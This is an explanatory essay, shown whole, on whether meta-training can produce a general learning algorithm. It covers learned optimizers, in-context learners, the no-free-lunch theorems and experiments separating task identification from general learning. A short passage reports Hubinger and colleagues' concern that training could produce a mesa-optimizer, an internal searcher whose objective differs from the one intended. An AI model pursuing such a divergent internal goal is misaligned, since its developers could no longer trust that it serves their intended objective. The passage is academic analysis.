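# Can Training Produce a General Learning Algorithm? The Evidence from Learned Optimizers and In-Context Learners

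## Learned optimizers, in-context learners and general-purpose search

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the part of machine learning that trains systems to be learning procedures. An ordinary neural network trained on photographs of cats and dogs learns to tell them apart, while a meta-learned system learns a way to get better at tasks. The interesting question is how well it does on a task that its training did not include. The idea goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1987. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) used a small trained network in place of the hand-written algorithm that normally trains neural networks.

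The same hand-written learning procedure, only a few lines of code, can train image classifiers, language models and game-playing programs, even though the people who wrote it had seen hardly any of these problems. Researchers have spent a decade trying to find out whether training can produce a procedure that works as widely, or only procedures that work on tasks similar to those used in training.

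### Two loops

Meta-learning runs one loop inside another. The inner loop learns a single task. Suppose that the task is to train a network with weights φ. At each step the training program measures the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors, and computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss rises. An update rule U then turns the gradient into a change of the weights:

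φ(t+1) = φ(t) − U(gradient; θ)

Here t counts the steps, and θ is the set of numbers that determine how the rule behaves. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest hand-designed rule, U is the gradient multiplied by a constant step size α, so θ is just α. Adam, the usual default, also uses running averages of past gradients. A learned optimizer keeps the equation but makes U a small neural network with weights θ. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) set the problem up this way in *VeLO*, for an optimizer whose training took about four thousand TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip).

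The outer loop adjusts θ. It draws a batch of tasks, runs the inner loop on each, and computes an outer loss:

L(θ) = the average, over tasks, of the loss that the inner loop reaches

The outer loop then changes θ slightly to reduce L, and starts again with new tasks. This process is called meta-training. Tasks that come from one generator, such as all linear functions of ten variables, form a task family, and the outer loop draws tasks from a probability distribution called the meta-training distribution. Some experimenters add up the loss over the whole inner run instead of using only its final value. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this because the final loss alone gave the outer loop no direct signal about the earlier steps.

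Meta-training takes a lot of compute because every evaluation of L requires training a batch of networks. An optimizer meta-trained on a single task can be excellent at that task, as Metz and colleagues point out, but the outer loop uses far more compute than the optimizer will ever save there. Meta-training is therefore worthwhile only if θ transfers to other tasks, preferably ones much larger than the outer loop had the compute to run.

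### Learning with frozen weights

An in-context learner does not update its weights in its inner loop. The two common kinds of task help show how it can still learn.

In supervised learning, the learner receives examples with the right answers attached and has to predict the answer for a new input. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards instead of right answers, and has to find by trial and error a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function from the data collected so far to a policy. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison et al., 2022) gives the supervised counterpart, a function from a set of examples and a query to a prediction, which counts as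 a learning algorithm if its predictions improve as the set of examples grows.

Both definitions allow the weights to stay fixed. For example, in a set of tasks where y is roughly a multiple of x and the multiple differs between tasks, one fixed formula works for every task. It sums x·y over the examples, divides by the sum of x², and multiplies the result by the query. Suppose the true multiple is 3 and the examples, with a little noise, are (1, 3.2), (2, 5.8) and (3, 9.1). For the query x = 5, the right answer is 15. The formula returns 16 after one example, 14.8 after two and 15.04 after three. Its predictions improve while the formula stays the same, because all the task-specific information is in the input and the sums computed from it.

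A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is with its weights frozen a fixed formula too, only a vastly larger one. As examples pass through it, its activations (the intermediate values of the computation) come to carry information about the task, and the answer to the query depends on them. The outer loop did its work beforehand. Kirsch and colleagues chose the weights θ to minimise

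J(θ) = the average, over tasks, of Σⱼ loss( f_θ(first j − 1 examples, xⱼ), yⱼ )

Each term scores the prediction that the network f_θ makes after j − 1 examples, so the weights that score best are those that extract the most information from the available examples. Large language models develop a similar ability without deliberate meta-training. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes their ordinary training on text as the outer loop and the processing of examples in a prompt as the inner loop.

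In-context reinforcement learning follows the same pattern, with the agent's own observations, actions and rewards as the input. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define it as adaptation in which the parameters stay fixed at test time and later decisions improve because of evidence in the context. Under this definition, merely conditioning on a prompt is not enough. One well-known method, algorithm distillation, trains a transformer on the recorded learning histories of another algorithm.

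Improvement in context doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a general learning algorithm, because the network may be using its input to identify which training task it faces and then acting as it would have in training. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report this as one hypothesis for why early in-context reinforcement learning systems did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites counterevidence from bandit problems (choices among several options with unknown payoffs) in which the best options at test time are the opposite of the best ones in training. Agents with frozen weights improve on these problems too, which memory of particular training tasks cannot explain. This result doesn't show how far beyond bandits the same process would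 work.

### General-purpose search and retargeting

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and worried that its objective might differ from the one its makers trained it on. They defined optimizers by their internal structure, so a bottle cap is not one, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. A learned optimizer is not a clear case of a mesa-optimizer, because optimizing is its assigned task. Hubinger and colleagues thought that, of existing work, research on agents that learn to do reinforcement learning came closest to producing a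 mesa-optimizer.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the related notion of general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. For example, a route planner accepts any start and destination on its map. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that a user can give it a different goal by changing an input, without changing the program. The range need not cover everything, since no procedure solves all problems efficiently. The search can also build on partial solutions, as when a route planner gets from Los Angeles to Seattle using shorter routes to the cities in between, so it need not list complete plans and discard the bad ones.

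Learned optimizers and in-context learners are much easier to examine than ordinary trained networks. If an ordinary network contains a search procedure, it is somewhere in the weights, with no obvious place to insert a new goal. In learned optimizers and in-context learners, the outer loop trains the learning procedure itself, and that procedure takes the task as an input. An experimenter can give a learned optimizer the gradients of a different loss, or change the rewards an in-context agent receives, and compare the result with that of a hand-designed algorithm on the same task. We also know that general procedures exist and can be tiny, since SGD is one, but we don't yet know whether an outer loop finds something like it.

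In-context learners provide stronger evidence than learned optimizers that training can produce a general learning algorithm. A learned optimizer receives a gradient at each step, computed by a hand-written algorithm, which gives it a downhill direction on any differentiable loss. Some of its generality therefore comes from the gradient. Kirsch and colleagues make this point about meta-learning methods with built-in gradient descent, which inherit the way gradient descent generalizes. An in-context learner receives only raw examples or rewards, so when it transfers, more of its generality comes from training.

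### A step size trained on the wrong curvatures

The smallest learned optimizer has one trainable number, and its failure outside its training range takes a line of arithmetic. Let the task be to find the minimum of f(x) = ½hx², a parabola with its lowest point at x = 0 and a curvature h that sets how steep the sides are. The gradient is hx. A step of gradient descent therefore gives

x − αhx = (1 − αh)x

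and the distance from the minimum changes by the factor |1 − αh| at every step, a standard result that lecture slides from the University of Toronto state for convex quadratics in general.

Now meta-train α on tasks with curvatures from 1 to 2. To make the slowest case as fast as possible, balance the two ends of the range: 1 − α at h = 1 must equal 2α − 1 at h = 2. This gives α = 2/3. The error then shrinks at least threefold per step on every task in the range. (An outer loss that averages the squared error after one step, over curvatures spread evenly from 1 to 2, picks 9/14, or about 0.64, which is nearly the same.)

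At h = 10 the factor is 1 − 20/3, or −5.67. Each step overshoots the minimum and lands more than five times as far away on the other side, so after ten steps an initial error of 1 has grown to about 34 million. At h = 0.01 the factor is 0.993, and the rule needs about 165 steps to make the progress it makes in one step on its worst training task. The boundary of the safe region is h = 3, where x bounces between two points forever. So the rule works a little beyond its training range, but it diverges when h is too large and converges very slowly when h is too small.

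A more flexible rule could do far better by taking one trial step and dividing the change in the gradient by the change in x. This gives the curvature h, and a step of size 1/h then lands exactly on the minimum, whatever the curvature. The rule would score highly in an outer loop that trains on curvatures from 1 to 2. A variant that computes h and then clips it to that interval would get exactly the same score, because the two rules behave identically on the training tasks. At h = 10, however, the variant clips its estimate to 2, takes a step of size ½, multiplies the error by −4 and diverges. Which rule meta-training produces depends on factors other than the outer loss, such as the network's architecture and how the outer loop updates it.

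The same stability condition applies to larger learned optimizers. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022) analyses a simple linear learned optimizer on quadratics with many variables, where a matrix replaces the factor 1 − αh. If any eigenvalue of the matrix (its scaling factor along a particular direction) lies outside the unit circle, the run diverges. Three changes to the optimizer, including weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, together brought all the eigenvalues inside the circle.

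### Four degrees of distance

Meta-generalization is how well a meta-trained procedure learns tasks it was not meta-trained on. Reports of it often describe the test tasks as "out-of-distribution". *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) defines a task as out-of-distribution if it has probability zero in meta-training and positive probability at test time. This definition covers both a parabola with h = 2.1 and a problem unrelated to parabolas, so the term needs to be accompanied by a measure of how far the test tasks are from the meta-training tasks.

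The easiest test is a new task from the same family. Beck and colleagues give the example of an agent that meta-trains on reaching unknown goals on a circle around its starting point and then has to find a new goal on that circle. A slightly harder test stays in the same family but goes outside the training range, such as goals on a circle twice as wide, or curvatures of 10 after training on curvatures of 1 to 2.

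The next test is transfer to a new family of tasks that shares structure with the training tasks. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, meta-trained an optimizer with 37,389 parameters on four classification networks, each with fewer than 10,000 parameters, and then used it unchanged on language, vision and graph models. On a small GPT-style language model it reached a validation loss of 4.250 against Adam's 4.268, and on a vision transformer it reached 31.7% test accuracy against 28.0%. But Adam ran with its default settings, and it trained the language model's input and output layers even in the learned optimizer's run. When the learned optimizer updated all the parameters, each step on the GPT model took 2.3 times as long as with Adam. The optimizer did transfer to new kinds of model, but its practical gain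 on language models is doubtful. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, still describe learned optimizers as often unable to compete with hand-designed ones, and attribute this to meta-training that favours short runs on particular tasks.

People can't easily judge by eye how much structure two families of problems share. Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer on a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. It still beat the hand-designed optimizers when they doubled the units and when they added a second layer. But it failed when they replaced the sigmoid activation function (the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input) with ReLU, another common one, even though this looks like the smallest of the three changes.

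*An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) tests a model that imitates existing methods for choosing the settings of a training run. It evaluates the model separately on new tasks within search spaces seen in training and on search spaces absent from training, which include four standard mathematical test functions. On the known spaces, the model closely tracks the methods it imitates, and on the absent ones it performs comparably to them.

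The most distant case is the unrelated family, which shares only the format of inputs and outputs with the meta-training distribution. For example, the formula for multiples could be given pairs in which x is a card number and y is its check digit. The pairs have the right format, but the formula cannot use the rule that links them, so a thousand examples are no more useful than three. None of the published tests of learned optimizers described here used an unrelated family. Choi and colleagues, like Metz and colleagues before them, moved their optimizers between very different networks, but every network supplied true gradients of a loss.

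## When is a task family unrelated? The no-free-lunch theorems

To test a learning procedure on an unrelated task family, an experimenter needs to know what makes a family unrelated and whether any procedure could do well on one. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search algorithms in 1997, bear on both questions. They prove that all search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. The further conclusion that no outer loop can find an algorithm that is better in general requires premises that the theorems don't supply.

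### Every search algorithm has the same average

A search algorithm, in this setting, faces an unknown function f that assigns a value to each point of a finite set. It looks at one point at a time, sees the value there, and chooses the next point in the light of the values so far. It never looks at the same point twice. It also treats the function as a black box, meaning that it has no access to the function's formula or gradient. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, gives the theorem in this form:

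Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are any two search algorithms, d is a sequence of m values, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a's first m evaluations of f return d. The sum runs over every possible function on the points. If an algorithm makes no random choices, each probability is 0 or 1, so the sum counts the functions for which the algorithm obtains d, and this count is the same for every such algorithm. Any score that depends only on the observed values, such as the best value so far, therefore has the same average over all functions for every algorithm.

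Three points, each with a value of 0 or 1, are enough to see this. There are eight possible functions, from 000 to 111. Suppose the aim is to find a 1 within two looks. Looking at the first point and then the second fails only on 000 and 001, so it succeeds on six of the eight functions. Every other pair of points also fails on exactly two. Choosing the second point based on the first value doesn't help, because the search continues only if that value was 0.

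McDermott borrows a short explanation of the theorem from Joseph Culberson. Picking one of the eight functions at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each point, and it makes no difference if we toss the coin for a point only when the algorithm looks there. The algorithm decides which coin comes next, but the coins are all alike, so its choice doesn't affect the values it sees.

Suppose an outer loop draws tasks only from the four functions whose values never fall from left to right: 000, 001, 011 and 111. If the searcher can check only one point, the last point is 1 on three of these functions, the middle point on two and the first point on one. Meta-training will produce a searcher that checks the last point. On the functions whose values never rise (000, 100, 110 and 111), this searcher finds a 1 only on 111, whereas picking a point at random would succeed half the time.

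| Point of the single look | All 8 functions | Never falling | The other 4 functions | Never rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Middle | 4 of 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Last | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In every row, the successes on the never-falling functions and on the other four functions add up to 4. The searcher therefore loses exactly as many successes on the functions left out of training as it gains on its training family.

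### The families on which all algorithms tie

The average over all functions includes a great many that nobody would want to search. But in 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that algorithms also tie on much smaller families. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) states the 2001 result as follows: if every function in a family is equally likely, all algorithms perform identically on the family if and only if it is closed under permutation. Closed under permutation means that if a function is in the family, so is every function that assigns the same values to the points in a different order.

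In the three-point example, a closed family that contains 001 must also contain 010 and 100. The eight functions therefore split into four groups, {000}, {001, 010, 100}, {011, 101, 110} and {111}, and a family is closed only if it consists of whole groups. Within a group, each evaluation draws one of the remaining values at random, whichever point the algorithm chooses.

The never-falling family contains 001 but not 100. An algorithm that reads from left to right sees the sequence 0, 0, 1 only on 001. An algorithm that reads from right to left would see it only on 100, so it never sees it on this family. Because the two algorithms have different chances of seeing this sequence, they perform differently on some measure. Everitt and colleagues use this construction to show that whenever algorithms don't tie, even one that decides in advance which points to check can do better on some measure.

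*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) extends the result to families in which some functions are more likely than others. Algorithms then tie only if every function is as likely as each of its rearrangements. Igel and Toussaint also pointed out that closed families are a negligible share of all families. On three points with two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty families are closed, and on four points only 31 of 65,535 are. Real problems are not a random draw from all families, however, so one has to examine a particular family to know whether the theorem applies to it. McDermott reports that critics raised this objection, arguing that any specific family is improbable if families are chosen at random.

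### The argument against general learned search

The argument that these theorems rule out general learned search has three premises. The first is that a meta-trained procedure is an algorithm, so the theorems cover it. The second is that its tasks are drawn uniformly from all possible functions. The third is that being general means beating the alternatives on average over all those tasks. If all three are true, no meta-trained procedure can be general, however broad its training.

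It is hard to deny that a network with frozen weights is an algorithm, but the theorem for search applies only to black-box procedures, and a learned optimizer isn't one because it receives gradients. For in-context learners, the relevant theorem is Wolpert's 1996 version for supervised learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes it as showing that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all two-class problems. For example, there are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. Suppose a learner sees a function's first two values and predicts the third. Whatever it sees, two of the eight functions fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

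The theorems also compare algorithms only on functions over the same set of points. McDermott notes that researchers often forget this restriction and wrongly conclude from the theorems that success on small problems must bring failure on large ones. We need other evidence to determine whether an optimizer meta-trained on small networks will work on large ones.

Most problems that people want to solve are not an even sample of all functions. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, describe an assumption of this kind as crucial to the theorems. One of McDermott's counterexamples is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. On his six-city map, the best tour has length 6 and the worst has length 32, while the six tours that differ from the best by one small change all have length 8. If we swap the lengths of the best and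 worst tours, no set of distances between the cities fits the new list, because tours that share most of their roads must have fairly similar lengths. The rearranged function is therefore not a travelling salesman problem. This means the family is not closed under permutation, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that beats random search on every member of it.

In many problems, neighbouring points usually have similar values, and good points are often close to the best one. McDermott argues that standard algorithms already exploit these properties, because researchers kept the methods that worked. An algorithm can therefore beat random search on a family of problems without its users knowing why. He also argues that observers could not have arisen in a universe without exploitable regularities, because evolution relies on similar organisms having similar prospects. This is a reason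 to think that real problems have some structure, but we can't infer from it what structure the next family of tasks will have.

If a general procedure had to outperform others on average over all functions, then hill-climbing, Adam and every other hand-designed method would fail the test too. The theorems apply equally to algorithms designed by people and those produced by an outer training loop, so they can't explain why a learned procedure should transfer less widely than a hand-designed one, which is what experimenters want to know.

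### Does simplicity provide a free lunch?

If tasks are not an even sample of all functions, a natural alternative is that simple functions are more common. A function's simplicity can be measured by its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. Almost all functions are incompressible, meaning that no program for them is much shorter than a list of their values. Everitt and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with the universal distribution, under which the probability of f is proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability. Up to a constant factor, this is the distribution of functions produced by a computer whose program is chosen by random coin tosses.

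Under the universal distribution, some algorithms do better than others, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this free lunch is small. Under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm finds the maximum much faster on average than random search does. For example, a needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 everywhere except at one of a thousand points. A short program can describe it, since the program only has to specify the point. But the thousand such functions form a closed family, so every algorithm needs about 500 looks on average to find the point. McDermott discusses a related theorem that every function that suits an algorithm has a partner of similar complexity on which random search does better. Exchanging a function's best and worst values produces such a partner. Simplicity alone therefore does little to make a function easy to search.

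It seems to help more with prediction. Goldblum and colleagues prove a no-free-lunch theorem for data with random labels. If there are n examples and C classes, then with high probability every classifier p has an average loss of at least

ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + smaller terms)

where K(p) is the length of the shortest program for the classifier. With two classes, a million examples and a classifier that fits into 10,000 bits, the loss cannot fall much below 0.686, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. A classifier can do better than that on random labels only by being long enough to store them.

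Goldblum and colleagues used small trained networks to compress the labels of most of the real tables of data they tried, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into the shape of images. Networks designed for photographs still generalized on these tables, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Even language models with random weights favoured simple sequences.

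These results are good evidence that one architecture can suit many kinds of data, which counts against the idea that every field needs its own learner. They are weaker evidence about learned procedures, because a hand-written training algorithm fitted the image networks to each table, whereas an in-context learner has only the weights that meta-training gave it. Compressibility is also not enough for learning. The rule for check digits from the previous section has a very short program, but the formula for multiples still fails on it.

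### What meta-learning can reply

Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, accepts that an algorithm can do better than others only by specialising in the set of tasks that its built-in assumptions suit, which he calls its region of efficiency. The no-free-lunch theorems give no method for finding the right assumptions, and he proposes meta-learning as one, since it can extract the regularities that related tasks share. Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost had already defended meta-learning against the theorems in 2005, using what they called the weak assumption of machine learning, that the process that generates our learning problems does not make all functions equally likely.

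Wolpert himself thinks that such an assumption achieves very little. In Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, he writes that the uniform distribution was never meant as a description of the world. It was a tool for comparing algorithms. What matters more, in his view, is a formula that holds for every distribution. In simplified form:

average score of algorithm a = Σ_f P(f) · (score of a on f)

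The probabilities P(f) depend on the world and the scores depend on the algorithm, so an algorithm does well to the extent that it scores high on the functions that are likely. We can't infer just from P being non-uniform which algorithms do better, or even that any do, because algorithms also tie on some non-uniform distributions, such as one that makes 001, 010 and 100 equally likely and rules out the other five functions. Wolpert also proves that algorithms tie when their performance is averaged over all possible distributions P.

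The outer loss has the same form, except that P is the meta-training distribution and the scores are losses. Meta-training therefore fits the procedure to a distribution, as Wolpert says a designer should. If it succeeds completely, the result is the Bayes-optimal procedure for that distribution. Meta-learning needs the tasks met in use to resemble the meta-training tasks in the ways that the procedure exploits, which is a stronger assumption than the one Giraud-Carrier and Provost named.

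By Wolpert's argument, the outer loop cannot establish that resemblance just by observing many tasks. He considers recording how algorithms perform on real problems and training a model to predict which will do best on the next one. This is itself a supervised learning problem, so the theorem for supervised learning applies to it. In his example, Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far, but that record is consistent with as many possible universes in which Jones starts to win as in which Smith keeps winning. Likewise, a learned optimizer's wins over Adam on a hundred tasks do not by themselves show that it will keep winning.

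He makes a similar point about cross-validation, the practice of choosing between algorithms by their results on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible functions, choosing the algorithm with the worst results works as well as choosing the one with the best. Wolpert regards our confidence in held-back data as a belief about the world that no one has stated exactly. An outer loop that selects θ by its results on sampled tasks depends on the same belief. All of experimental science depends on it too, so this is a reason for caution about proofs but hardly a reason to distrust the outer loop in particular.

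Learning from past tasks is more promising if new tasks come from the same source as old ones. Liu and Guyon (2021), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, assume that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and ask when a system that recommends algorithms can "defeat" the theorem. Schurz (2016) considers prediction strategies that build on the past success of other methods, and argues that some can dominate other methods in the long run without contradicting the theorem. Both papers give some support to learning from past performance, but Liu and Guyon's assumption fails when a test family comes from a different source.

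Hand-designed optimizers seem to escape this difficulty because their users supply assumptions with each new problem. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) argues that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that receives only data, and so must have its assumptions built in. Many standard algorithms also require a model as input, and the model carries the assumptions. With SGD, for example, the user supplies a network and a loss, which contain most of the assumptions about the problem. A learned optimizer is given a network and a loss too. An in-context learner receives only examples, so its assumptions have to come from its weights, unless the examples indicate which assumptions to use.

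### A version without averages

Some no-free-lunch results do not use averages, so objections to averaging do not apply to them. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) studies learners that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each bit before it appears. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many, and this comparison requires no probability distribution.

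Belot quotes a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that gives, for any computable learner, a sequence on which it fails. Each bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts. For example, take a learner that first guesses 0 and afterwards always repeats the last bit. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the learner gets every bit wrong despite the simple pattern. A better learner would predict alternation for as long as the sequence has alternated from the start, and repeat the last bit otherwise. It succeeds on the alternating sequence and wherever the old learner did, but the same construction gives another sequence on which it fails.

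The construction uses only the learner's own predictions, so the sequence is computable whenever the learner is. Assuming that the real world is computable therefore does not avoid the problem. Belot shows that even if both the learner and the source of the sequences must be computable, the sequences on which the learner succeeds are vanishingly rare in a topological sense ("effectively meagre"). This limit applies to meta-trained networks, which are computable learners, and no amount of meta-training will remove it. The limit rules out a learner that succeeds on everything, but it allows some learners to succeed on far more than others, and in the example one learner was strictly more general than another.

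### What "unrelated" means

Suppose the learner that sees the first two values of a three-point function and predicts the third is meta-trained on the never-falling functions. Always predicting 1 and repeating the second value are each right on three of the four functions. No rule does better, and the outer loss is the same for both. On the never-rising functions, always predicting 1 is right on only one of the four, while repeating the second value is still right on three.

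In the training family, the last value is usually 1 and neighbouring values are usually the same. One rule uses the first regularity and the other uses the second. The never-rising family keeps the second regularity but reverses the first. Whether it counts as related to the training family therefore depends on which regularity one considers, and whether a procedure transfers to it depends on which one the procedure uses.

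A regularity of a task family is a feature that lets some rule do better than chance on it, where chance means random guessing or random search. A test family is unrelated to a meta-training distribution if it has the same input and output format, but no regularity of that distribution lets a rule do better than chance on it. By this definition, the never-rising functions in the prediction task are a new family with shared structure, not an unrelated one, even though a learner that always predicts 1 does worse than chance on them. A learner's failure doesn't prove that a family is unrelated, because the learner may have missed a shared regularity.

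The definition must count only regularities that we can describe without listing the two families. Otherwise, two families could count as related merely because a long enough rule can recognise which one is present and switch to a separate method for it. Applying this restriction takes some judgement, so experimenters may disagree about which families are related.

On this reading, a procedure is more general when it can use the regularities of a wider range of task families. A procedure that relies on neighbouring points having similar values is more general than one that relies on the last point being high, because far more of the problems people care about have the first property. No procedure can use every regularity, but the theorems don't rule out an outer loop finding a procedure that uses regularities as widespread as those behind hand-designed algorithms.

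Under this definition, an unrelated task family is a useful test only if some other known algorithm can learn it. Random labels share no regularity with any training distribution, but every learner performs at chance on them, so we learn nothing about a particular learner from its failure. Check digits are a better test because a learner that considers rules of modular arithmetic could find the rule from a modest number of examples.

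## Learning a task or recognising it

Suppose the meta-training distribution contains only three tasks, y = 2x, y = 3x and y = 7x, each with a little noise. A network might learn to estimate the multiple from the examples. Or it might store the numbers 2, 3 and 7 and use the examples only to choose between them, which is task identification. After the single example (1, 3.2), the first network predicts 16 for x = 5, while the second predicts 15, which is correct. But on a new task with a multiple of 4.5, the second network chooses 3, predicts 15 instead of 22.5, and becomes more confident as it sees more examples.

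Both networks improve in context on the training tasks, but the one that cannot learn anything new does better on them, so an experimenter who tested only on those tasks would prefer it.

### Four behaviours and how to tell them apart

Kirsch and colleagues sort networks' behaviour into four types by whether their predictions improve as more examples arrive and whether they do well on tasks absent from meta-training. To tell the types apart, they measure how much a network gains from the examples by subtracting the accuracy of its first prediction in a sequence from the accuracy of its last. They do this on tasks from meta-training, on new tasks built from the same dataset, and on tasks built from a different dataset.

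| Behaviour | Gain on seen tasks | Gain on unseen tasks | Gain on an unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorization | None: accurate from the start | None: inaccurate throughout | None: inaccurate throughout |
| Task identification | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |
| Zero-shot generalization | None: accurate from the start | None: accurate from the start | None: accurate from the start |
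| General learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gain is zero for both memorization and zero-shot generalization, so distinguishing them also requires measuring accuracy on unseen tasks.

The distinction is harder to test in large language models because nobody has a list of the tasks in their training text. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which models performed a task accurately even though the example answers in the prompt were random. Random answers cannot teach a task, so Lampinen and colleagues conclude that models may often recover tasks from training instead of learning something new.

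### One dataset turned into thousands of tasks

Kirsch and colleagues tested whether a plain transformer, with no learning rule built in, could become a general learner. They called the result GPICL, for General-Purpose In-Context Learner. Meta-training needs many tasks, which they made from a single dataset, such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task they multiplied every image by a matrix of random numbers and shuffled the ten labels, so the digit 4 might be labelled 7 in one task and 2 in the next.

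The matrix mixes all the pixels together, so the images look like noise to a person, but it hardly changes the distances between them. With 3,072 input values per image, the distance between two images usually changes by less than about 3%, so two images of a 4 that were close together stay close together. The labels are shuffled to rule out zero-shot generalization. A model can't know the name of a class without reading the examples, so its first prediction on a new task can only be a guess, with a one in ten chance of being right.

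The transformer reads a sequence of 100 images with their labels and predicts each label before seeing it. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that see one image at a time. The number of tasks these could handle grew in proportion to their size, as one would expect of networks that store each task in their weights. But above a certain size and number of tasks, the transformers could suddenly handle a seemingly unlimited number, including new ones.

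The transformers went through three phases as the number of meta-training tasks grew. With few tasks, they memorized the tasks and did not benefit from the examples. With more, the examples helped only on tasks seen in training, which is task identification. With at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks, the examples also helped on unseen tasks and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The change from memorizing to generalizing was abrupt. When Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 copies of a smaller transformer at each of several task numbers, almost every copy either memorized or generalized. At around 6,000 tasks, some copies memorized and others generalized, and with many more tasks, all of them generalized.

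Whether a run reaches the last phase also depends on its length, so a run that fails to generalize may have ended too soon. With 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, the outer loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau the loss on unseen tasks rose, because the network was memorizing small biases in its training data. Larger batches shortened the plateau and more tasks lengthened it. Using the same label order in a fixed fraction of each batch removed the plateau, and the network still generalized.

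The size of the learner's memory also mattered. An in-context learner's weights are frozen, so it has to keep what it learns in its state, the numbers that carry information from the examples to the next prediction. The state has a fixed size in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, but grows with every example in a transformer, which can look back at all of them. Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures at various sizes and found that those with equal state size learned about equally well, even though their parameter counts differed markedly. Poor transfer in a recurrent network with a small state is therefore weak evidence against meta-training in general.

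The table below gives each method's accuracy on the hundredth image after 99 examples. All the meta-learned methods had trained on tasks made from MNIST. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. MAML is gradient descent from meta-learned starting weights, the LSTM is a recurrent network, and VSML is an in-context learner with weight sharing built in.

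| Test dataset | SGD | MAML | LSTM | GPICL | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.3% | 53.7% | 25.4% | 73.7% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50.8% | 48.4% | 28.1% | 62.2% | 68.5% |
| KMNIST | 37.9% | 36.3% | 18.1% | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| Random points | 100.0% | 99.8% | 58.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR10 | 14.8% | 17.4% | 12.1% | 19.4% | 24.1% |
| SVHN | 10.2% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 14.6% | 17.5% |

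GPICL beat SGD on every image dataset, including the four it had not trained on, but the SGD baseline is modest. Kirsch and colleagues tuned it on MNIST and settled on a classifier with no hidden layers, updated with Adam once per example. Several passes over the 99 examples might have improved its accuracy. GPICL's lead on CIFAR10 is also small. Each GPICL figure averages 768 predictions, so its margin of error is about three points either way, and guessing would score 10%.

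The perfect scores on random points are possible because the test has only ten points, which recur throughout the sequence, so a learner needs only to remember the label it saw with each. No learner could predict those random labels before seeing them.

### Are the image datasets different task families?

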